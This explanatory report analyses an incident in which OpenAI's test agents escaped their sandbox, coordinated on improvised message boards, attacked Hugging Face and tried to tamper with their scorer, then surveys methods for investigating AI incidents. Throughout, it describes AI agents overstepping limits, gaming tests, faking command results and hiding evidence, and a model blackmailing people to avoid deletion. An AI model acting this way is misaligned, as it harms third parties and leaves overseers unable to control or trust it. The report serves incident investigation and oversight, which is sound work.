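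Outsiders have continued to find incidents that OpenAI had missed or not disclosed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report, describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but they found no sign of a successful breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but its August report mentioned only an agent using one exposed credential to look for a file.

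Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this activity in May could have prevented the attack in July. It would at least have given OpenAI a better reason to act, because the agents were testing an outside company's defences. The internal team saw forbidden internet access about two weeks later, but there is no evidence that it knew about the earlier probing.

The same Reuters report covers an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff learned that its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had traced the activity. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case, in which the company knew that agents had taken over a German wiki, much as they had earlier used the package server, but kept quiet about it.

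California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, suggests that the public record is still far from complete. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded, and some of the unpublished cases may have been minor. But the 27 are unlikely to be representative, because some became public only after outsiders found traces on websites and in public software libraries. Escapes that left traces only inside OpenAI are probably missing from the 27, and an investigator would need those cases to judge how often OpenAI's containment had failed.

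## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: why the agents behaved as they did

A way out of the sandbox let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, and hundreds of them attacked it although nobody had told them to. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to the combination of tasks they could not solve, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents. It also found that training had rewarded agents for some of the same behaviour.

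Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from searching old transcripts after the breach. Such searches can show correlation but rarely causation. In one later experiment, however, OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and software and measured the effect.

### Tasks that no model had solved

In July, as in May, agents turned to the package server when they could not solve their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agent that started July's main message board. The agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had to exploit a bug whose output the program discards, so the bug could not reveal the flag. The agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same server, and it left them a message asking for ideas.

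Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI has not published how many tasks the agents discussed. The table uses 200 as an assumed figure, but the comparison between the two percentages does not depend on it.

| | Tasks in the test | Tasks discussed | Share discussed |
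|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 198 | 186 | 93.9% |
| Solved at least once | 700 | 14 | 2.0% |

Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board.

This is stronger evidence than most correlations because OpenAI assigned the tasks. The agents most inclined to cheat could not have created the gap by choosing the hardest tasks, so something about the unsolved tasks made agents more likely to use the board.

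But the figure does not prove that the tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If the same share of tasks has no legitimate solution, that is about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. Models must then have found the right flag in at least 70 of them. They may have used other weaknesses, since OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent obtained the flag.

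The figure also mixes the effect of task difficulty with that of running time. Agents stop once they solve their task, so an agent that cannot solve its task runs longer and has more time to come across the board.

Finally, the ratio compares tasks, not agents. A task counts as discussed even if only one of the agents working on it mentions it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread them evenly across the tasks, at least 4,400 agents had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so an unsolved task was not enough on its own to make an agent use it. OpenAI adds that agents with harder tasks could also be more likely to join the attack on Hugging Face, but it gives no figures.

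Keeping unsolved tasks in the test was reasonable, because a test of dangerous abilities should detect a model's first success on one. But OpenAI could see from its own results which tasks no model had solved, and it could have let agents declare a task impossible. When Anthropic gave its research model that option, the model took it in every replay. OpenAI does not report trying this.

### What training had rewarded

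OpenAI gives two examples of reward hacking from the training of the models involved. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, although it could test inputs against a hidden copy. It found a flaw that gave it access to the copy, submitted an exact duplicate and was rewarded.

In the other, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, which the site gave it no way to set. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had far more control over the machine than anyone had intended. It used that control to change the time, and training rewarded this as well.

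OpenAI then searched the chains of thought from past training. Cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mild, such as finding answers on public websites. In one run that helped produce the internal research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no legitimate reason to use, especially when the expected tools were missing or broken.

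Training very likely contributed, since OpenAI has found particular cases in which it rewarded such behaviour. The rise itself is weaker evidence. It covers only part of one training run, and a model becomes more capable as it trains, so it may probe more simply because it gets better at finding openings. A proper test would be to train two copies of the same model, with the broken tasks repaired for one of them, and compare the results. OpenAI has not reported such a test. The closest is Anthropic's experiment with defective training environments, but that did not use an OpenAI model.

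Some broken tasks are hard to avoid when training models at OpenAI's scale. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and that some shortcuts are what a user would want from an intelligent agent. Its failure to notice the trend sooner is harder to excuse. OpenAI found the trend only after the breach, in reasoning the agents had written during training, so regular searches of that reasoning could have revealed it earlier.

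### Persistence and time

OpenAI had trained the research model to work persistently, and its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. To find the limits of their abilities, OpenAI also let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. Many ran for several days. Agents that were allowed more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board.

OpenAI set these limits itself, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than the training trends are. However, it has not published whether agents with different limits had the same mix of tasks. The result also does not show whether the cause was a persistent character or extra time. If an agent had a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of discovering the board in any hour, its chance would be about 10 per cent over 10 hours and about 38 per cent over 48 hours, with no change in the model. Shorter runs would help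 if time is the main cause, but OpenAI would have to change the training if the main cause is trained persistence.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. These shares do not establish whether the research model's special training made its agents more likely to join, because the number of agents OpenAI launched on each model is not public. If 95 per cent of all the agents launched ran on the research model, agents on the two models were equally likely to join. The agents running on Sol do show that the behaviour was not unique to an experimental prototype.

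### Cooperation through improvised channels

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which exchange messages through an official tool. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found that agents occasionally communicated without that tool. Typically, one agent wrote a note in a shared part of the system, often as a reminder to itself or to test something. Another agent found the note, inferred that it was not alone, and began to reply. Training sometimes reinforced this communication too.

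In the training run that OpenAI measured, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, which suggests that they were still rare. The flat overall rate fits better with the idea that training made the agents' rare exchanges more useful to them than with the idea that it simply made them talk more.

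OpenAI believes the habit came from training with the official tool, where cooperation helps agents succeed. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has reported training a comparable model without the tool.

Wijk and colleagues found further signs of a general tendency. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had started a different message board five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented the personal mailbox separately. Shared training could explain these repeated inventions, but any sufficiently capable agents might think of the same solution in the same environment. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also left public messages for other agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which is a reason not to attribute the behaviour solely to OpenAI's methods.

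### OpenAI's rerun with production safeguards

After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their ExploitGym task. In some comparisons, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI replaced the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the longer instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products.

This is the most direct evidence in OpenAI's report about what could have prevented the behaviour, because OpenAI changed the conditions and observed the result. It suggests that the agents' disposition was not fixed and that instructions to stay within bounds can have a large effect. According to Wijk and colleagues, July's agents had already been clearly told to use only the intended weakness and that any other approach would fail. Many responded by trying to make other approaches look legitimate, so a warning about the score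 may be much less effective than a direct instruction not to attack outside systems.

OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, with good reason. It has not published the number of runs or the rate of attacks in either condition. It changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which mattered. It attributes the software to ChatGPT in one passage and to its programming agent, Codex, in another. It does not name the models it tested. OpenAI had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the rerun may not have included the model that drove the attack.

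A large ratio can also depend on very few events. Suppose agents attack infrastructure in 100 of 500 runs with the research instructions and in 1 of 500 with the product instructions. That is a hundredfold reduction, but two more attacks in the second group would make it only about 33-fold.

Even a true hundredfold reduction would not guarantee safety in a test this large. Reducing the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face by that factor would leave seven. Those seven might never have found one another, or one agent's discovery might have led all seven to attack. In the real attack, hundreds of agents joined after one found a way to extract files.

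In another preliminary experiment, OpenAI ran transcripts from the breach through the reviewing model it offers to Codex users. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. Greenblatt (2026), a short post also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had formally set the start at 26 June, but almost all the transcripts the researchers received were from 7 July or later.

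The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. These counts are fairly reliable because the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought. When they checked 100 random messages, they found the exact action that had produced 93 of them.

The inquiry might have reached much weaker conclusions. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, and the transcripts it had supplied by the end of the second visit covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It provided a nearly complete set on the third visit, and the researchers learned only then that some agents had successfully faked the results of their own commands.

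### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI says the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found a stranger motive. According to Greenblatt, agents on the board had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the correct answer to any task and passed.

The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned". Groups of agents then tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, tamper with the scorer, and falsify their transcripts. Many of them ended up at Hugging Face while searching for information about the scorer.

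The researchers had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. All 100 joined during the hour when the most agents did, and an agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
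| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 per cent of the agents, the main reason was understanding the scorer, and for about 30 per cent it was solutions or earlier attempts. The researchers warned that these two reasons overlap and that they had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

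If this account of the agents' motive is right, a false belief about how OpenAI scored the test helped cause the breach. Agents that knew the scoring method would have had much less reason to look for clues at Hugging Face. But the false belief would be a poor root cause, because an accurate one would have let the agents cheat successfully, and OpenAI would have received inflated test scores instead of a security incident.

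In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found strong evidence that agents often recognised their own or others' actions as unintended. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That reasoning contains two of OpenAI's three conditions. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it.

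A few agents set limits. One recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

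Many agents also helped others to their own detriment. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own run or make them fail their task, because the results would help the rest. Other agents recruited them, sometimes pressing them hard, and preferred those that were "poisoned" or nearly out of time. Reward hacking does not fully explain this, since an agent pursuing only its own score would avoid such risks unless it already expected to fail. Training in cooperation may explain the rest, and agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. The researchers could not investigate either possibility.

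### An OpenAI model as analyst

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long, so three people could not read them all in six days. They delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no evidence that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

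Sol had also powered some of the agents under investigation. A tendency to go along with other agents could therefore have affected both the attack and the analysis, which would be a common-cause failure. The risk is greatest for findings about motives and deception, where the researchers relied on Sol's judgment, and smaller for message counts, which they could check against stored records.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked command results. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log afterwards, though a log that accurately records a faked result can still mislead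 its readers.

### Questions outside the agreement

The agreement with OpenAI listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded how that behaviour had arisen during training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Critics of the inquiry objected to these limits. Their objection is serious for root-cause analysis, because a detailed account of what agents did in one week cannot show what made them likely to do it.

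The researchers also had no access to the research model, so they could not replay its decisions with altered evidence, which Anthropic did with its own models. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims, so the findings about training rest on OpenAI's account alone. OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property.

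OpenAI asked for an investigation into whether ExploitGym had contributed. This was a fair question, and the researchers concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look widely for ways to cheat. But the question limited the researchers to examining the effect of a test designed by outsiders, not the effect of OpenAI's own training.

In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the researchers back, gave them unredacted transcripts and answered many questions. The researchers took no payment and said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from allowing such inquiries had influenced some of their wording and redactions.

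### How rare the combination was

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Wijk and colleagues also emphasise the impossible tasks, but much of their report concerns how readily agents organised themselves once they could communicate.

In July one condition led to another, which weakens rarity as an explanation. Agents with unsolved tasks searched their environment, and long runs gave them time to find the board, where other agents gave them new goals. If three unrelated conditions each held in one test in 10, all three would coincide in one test in 1,000. The combination was much less surprising than that once OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of persistent agents on a test with 198 unsolved tasks.

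Earlier incidents also make a one-off coincidence less likely. The message board and unauthorised internet access in May arose during ordinary training tasks, not ExploitGym. OpenAI's review found that out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorised communication had risen during training. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

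OpenAI's description is more accurate for its customers than for its own research environment. Customers seldom run thousands of agents for days on impossible hacking tasks without the usual safeguards, so for them the incident was an outlier. In OpenAI's research environment, it was the most serious case of behaviour that had been recurring for two months.

The remedies depend on which description is right. A rare coincidence would mainly require repairs to the test and its sandbox, while a learned tendency would also require different training. OpenAI has promised both. It plans to penalise out-of-bounds behaviour more consistently, train agents to resist messages from unverified channels, and set levels of misbehaviour at which it must intervene during a training run. It will also test the alignment of models it uses only internally, which would include models like the one behind most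 of the attack.

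## How investigators establish causes in AI incidents

To establish a cause, investigators preserve the records, build a timeline, map who or what controlled each step, propose causes and then test them. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could count the agents' messages, but they could not test explanations for why the agents sent them, because they had no access to the model behind most of the attack.

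In a hypothetical case, a company hosts appointment software for dental practices. An engineer asks an agent to empty the test copy of one practice's database, but the agent deletes all 4,000 patient records from the live database. The latest usable backup is nine days old.

### Records and the timeline

Restarting the agent's machine or restoring the database could destroy evidence, so investigators copy both first. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* for preserving two kinds of context. The technical context includes what users asked, what the agent did and how its permissions changed. The organisational context includes who approved the design, which risks they had assumed would not arise and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem. Organisational records are easier to lose because no program writes them automatically.

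An agent should not be able to alter the copy of the record of its actions. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical infrastructure.

AI companies delete some records on a schedule. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work, such as handling money. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in seven months later only because it still had the test transcripts.

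A useful timeline records who could see each event as well as when it happened.

| Time | Event | Who could see it then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The nightly backup fails for the first time | Nobody; the warning goes to a former employee's address |
| 12 March, 09:00 | The engineer assigns the task | Engineer and agent |
| 09:04 | The test copy rejects an expired password | Agent |
| 09:06 | The agent finds another login in a settings file and uses it | Agent |
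| 09:09 | The agent runs a script that deletes the live records | Agent |
| 09:10 | The agent reports that the database is empty | Engineer and agent |
| 14:30 | The practice reports missing patients | Everyone |

People, rather than automated monitors, often report AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

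### Mapping control with CAST

Leveson based her investigation method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), on her theory that accidents result from inadequate control. Investigators first define the loss and the limits the system should have stayed within. They then diagram the controllers, which can be people, programs or departments, along with the commands each gives and the feedback each receives. For every controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that seemed right at the time. Finally, they look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or badly managed change, and recommend improvements.

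| Controller | Responsibility | Contribution to the loss | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Empty the test copy | Used a second login | Its instructions were to finish the task, and the file did not label the login as live |
| Approval program | Ask a person before any deletion | Let the script run | It checked only commands the agent typed directly |
| Engineer | Check the result | Accepted the report | The report did not name the database |
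| Infrastructure team | Protect logins and backups | Left a live login in a shared file and missed the backup failure | Until January only engineers used the file, and no warning had reached the team |
| Managers | Decide what agents may do | Extended agents to database work | They received figures on time saved but none on blocked or mistaken actions |

The rows share a weakness, which is that when the managers gave agents a new kind of work in January, nobody told the infrastructure team that agents would start reading its files. An investigation that covered only the agent and the engineer would have missed this. The last column explains the decisions, but not all of them were justified. Leaving the login in the file was tolerable while only engineers read it, but the managers had no good reason to skip a review before giving agents access to customers' data.

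The same map can help before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes Leveson's companion method for finding hazards in advance. For every command, analysts check whether harm could follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time or applied it for the wrong duration. Google tried the method on the reliability of its services, using only two engineers working part-time for five months. They found defects and judged that repairing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate relies on hindsight.

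### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the loss and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. An "and" gate means that every event below it must occur, while an "or" gate needs only one. Part of the tree for the dental records looks like this:

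- Permanent loss of recent records, which requires both:
  - deletion of the live records, which requires all of:
    - a login that reaches the live database **and** permits deletion
    - an agent that uses it, because of a wrong instruction **or** its own search for another login
    - no effective approval step
  - no recent backup, because the backup failed **or** something deleted it

The tree shows that one working backup would have prevented permanent loss, whatever the agent did. Investigators can also add probabilities to it. If an agent wrongly deletes live records in one job in 2,000, and no recent backup exists on one day in 50, permanent loss should occur in about one job in 100,000. This assumes that the two failures are independent. If the login also let the agent delete backups, a common-cause failure could destroy both the records and their backups, bringing the true rate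 close to one in 2,000.

Fault trees are good at revealing combinations of events, but they work best when investigators can tell whether each event happened. They handle vague instructions and missing feedback less well, which CAST was designed to analyze. CAST tends to produce a long list of contributing factors with no measure of how much each one mattered. With either method, investigators still have to test the possible causes they find.

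### Causes specific to agents

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for agents. It sorts causes into three groups and identifies the records that could confirm each one.

| Factors | What they cover | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the software around the model | System documentation, change logs, the system prompt, logs of the surrounding software |
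| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | User prompts, outside content the agent read, the version, state and errors of each tool |
| Cognitive | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The chain of thought, the agent's answers and its actions |

The chain of thought can also help with the other two groups. To reconstruct the incident, investigators also need the exact model version and settings, and in serious cases access to the model itself. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean only a visible flaw in behaviour, and they do not assume that agents think as people do.

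In the dental records case, the approval program's blind spot is a system factor, and the unlabelled login is a contextual one. The cognitive factor is still unknown. The agent may have misunderstood the situation by mistaking the live login for a test login, or it may have known the login was live and made a bad decision to go ahead. In the second case, a clearer label might not have stopped it.

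Public information often doesn't show why an AI system failed. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had confused the hidden text with a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed Copilot's activity logs and reasoning, and a record of how Microsoft changed its defences.

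### METR's questions and the access they require

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, preferably with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. The proposal groups its questions under two headings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

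Investigators should establish the scope and character of the behaviour, including which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. When examining the cause, they should ask whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes.

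METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and interview staff. It also wants investigators to be able to search the training data with automatic classifiers, for example to count how often similar behaviour occurred during training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower inquiries establish the basic facts first.

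The August inquiry by Wijk and colleagues was closer to that narrower kind, and left METR's questions about causes open.

### Rerunning the agent with one condition changed

Investigators can rerun an AI incident, unlike an aircraft crash, if the company has saved the model, the files and the conversation. They can restart the dental agent from its state at 09:04 hundreds of times, then change one condition and see whether the outcome changes.

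Suppose the agent uses the live login in 24 of 200 reruns, or 12 per cent. Investigators then add one sentence to tell it to stop and ask if it cannot open the test copy, and it uses the live login in 8 of another 200, or 4 per cent. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance in only about 0.6 per cent of such experiments. This is good evidence that the sentence helps, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 13 percentage points.

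With only 25 reruns of each version, the same rates would give 3 failures and 1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 61 per cent of the time, so the experiment would settle almost nothing. For true failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of reruns needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, where a change with no effect appears to have one in 5 per cent of experiments. The costs below are based on $10 a rerun.

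| True failure rates | Reruns of each version | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4% | about 180 | about $3,500 |
| 12% and 10% | about 3,800 | about $77,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 | about $940,000 |

Investigators need many reruns to study a rare failure, even when a change halves its rate. Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false positive. If investigators test 20 changes that have no effect, each at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. They should repeat any promising result with fresh reruns. They should also change one condition at a time, which OpenAI did not do when it replaced its agents' instructions and software together.

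In the dental example, the missing sentence accounts for about two-thirds of the failures, and the remaining 4 per cent must have other causes. Removing the live login from the file would eliminate this route, so the login's presence is a better candidate for the root cause.

### Telling a mistake from intent

Reruns can also test explanations of an agent's motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls harmful behaviour a mistake if the model did not realise it was doing harm, and misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent. The post lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers later found more innocent explanations. In one experiment, by Hopman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. It did so in 86 per cent of runs, but in 18 per cent after the researchers removed an instruction to consider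 how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals.

Those ten cases were chosen to support the post's argument, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent cause. Some of the explanations are only partly reassuring. One is that a Claude model took aggressive actions because it was too eager to complete the user's task, but such eagerness can still do serious harm.

A more detailed case in the post shows how to test rival explanations by their predictions. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to commit a small change to a program, but a checker blocked the commit until it had fixed many older errors. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the checker against its instructions. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the instructions, it should sometimes have advised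 someone else to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers then gave it a chance to steer a reviewer away from its shortcut, which it did not take. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, and found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly defying the developer. They acknowledged that it might have recognised the test or failed to understand the opportunity.

### Retraining without the suspected data

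A rerun can show that a condition matters, but not how the model came to respond to it that way. To investigate that, METR suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and compare the resulting models. Suppose the dental agent's developer suspects that 500 training tasks contributed to the behavior by rewarding agents for finding spare logins. It could train one group of models with those tasks and another without them, then run both groups from 09:04.

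Comparing one model trained with the suspect tasks to one trained without them would not be enough, because two models can differ by chance even when their training data is the same. Testing each model ten thousand times would measure its failure rate precisely, but would not show whether the missing tasks or chance explained the difference. Because training several large models is extremely expensive, researchers can use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training, but the result may not carry over to the full model. Anthropic's experiment with flawed environments added suspect data instead of removing it.

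### Where these experiments can mislead

The reliability of a rerun depends on how accurately investigators can reconstruct the original conditions. If the agent used a website that has since changed, they have to simulate the site's replies, perhaps with another language model.

The model may also recognise the reconstruction as a test and behave better than it did in the real incident, which is the usual concern, or worse. The Alignment Forum post cites work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models recognised which forbidden action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. Investigators can make the setting more realistic and check whether the result holds across several versions, though a model may still recognise the test.

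A model's chain of thought is a useful source of hypotheses but weak evidence of motive. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match what determines its actions. In the blackmail experiments, the models sometimes wrote about preserving themselves, but Macar and colleagues found that those sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. Investigators can run a similar check by changing or removing a sentence and rerunning the agent from that point.

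### Can a program find the decisive step?

Long logs make investigation slow, so researchers have tried to automate part of it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which teams of agents failed to answer a question. An algorithm built the teams in 126 of the logs, and the other 58 logs came from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand.

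Zhang and colleagues trace a failure to the agent and step responsible by looking for a decisive error, which they define as one whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failure logs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time on average. It found the exact step more often when it judged the steps one by one, but still only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for every method.

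| Method | Exact step, algorithm-built teams | Exact step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 12.5–13.5% | 3.5–5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast (2026) | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The ranges for GPT-4o cover tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced CHIEF, which turns a log into a graph of causes and effects before searching it. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank steps using the internal activity of a language model as it reads the log. The program had the best results in their comparison, which is also the source of the CHIEF figures above.

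ReCast reached a much higher 91.4 per cent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on part of it. But *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro came from deliberately injected errors. These may be easier to find than errors that arise naturally. When prompted to judge each step, GPT-5.6 Luna identified 64 per cent of the decisive steps in Who&When Pro, compared with 32 and 19 per cent in the two parts of Who&When. The lower figures are a better guide to real investigations, because the errors there are not deliberately injected.

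A perfect score on these benchmarks would still not amount to root-cause analysis, because they usually accept one answer and most failures have several causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead lets experts record several defensible answers for the same failure. A deeper limit is that the tools can select only from the agents' own actions. In the dental case, a perfect tool would identify the agent's use of the second login at 09:06 but could not identify the managers' decision in January.

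The tools may still help sort large numbers of failures. On the hand-built team, all three original methods correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often, although they were frequently wrong about individual logs.

### Hindsight bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and four ways it could have ended. He told some of them that one of these outcomes had occurred, then asked how likely each had been. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it happened, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know. Most did not notice that this had affected their judgment.

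Hindsight bias also affects memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. An engineer who tells investigators "I always thought that login was dangerous" may be sincere but wrong, so emails written before the incident are better evidence of what the engineer thought than interviews conducted afterward.

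In experiments, Fischhoff found that warning people about hindsight bias barely helped, but he and Paul Slovic reduced the bias by asking people to explain how the result could have been different. Investigators can do the same by writing down how each decision might have turned out well.

Investigators can also hide the outcome from some of the judges. To assess OpenAI's decision to continue its test on 27 June, an investigator could mix that day's alert with 50 others and show them to experienced responders who don't know which one preceded a breach. If most of the responders would have stopped the test after seeing that day's alert, the criticism is fair. But if they would have stopped the test for nearly every alert, that day's alert was less distinctive than it looks in hindsight.

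### What 44 incidents can establish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which, according to The Decoder, agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done.

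METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates the incidents on two scales. One measures overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed. The other measures deceptiveness, including lies to users and the destruction of evidence. Separate scales are useful because an agent can break out of a sandbox openly, or stay within bounds and lie about its results, and the two problems may need different remedies.

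The collection is good evidence that such behaviour is not limited to one company. Researchers can also use it to identify possible causes to test. For instance, if many of the incidents began with an impossible task, researchers could rerun agents with and without a permitted way to give up.

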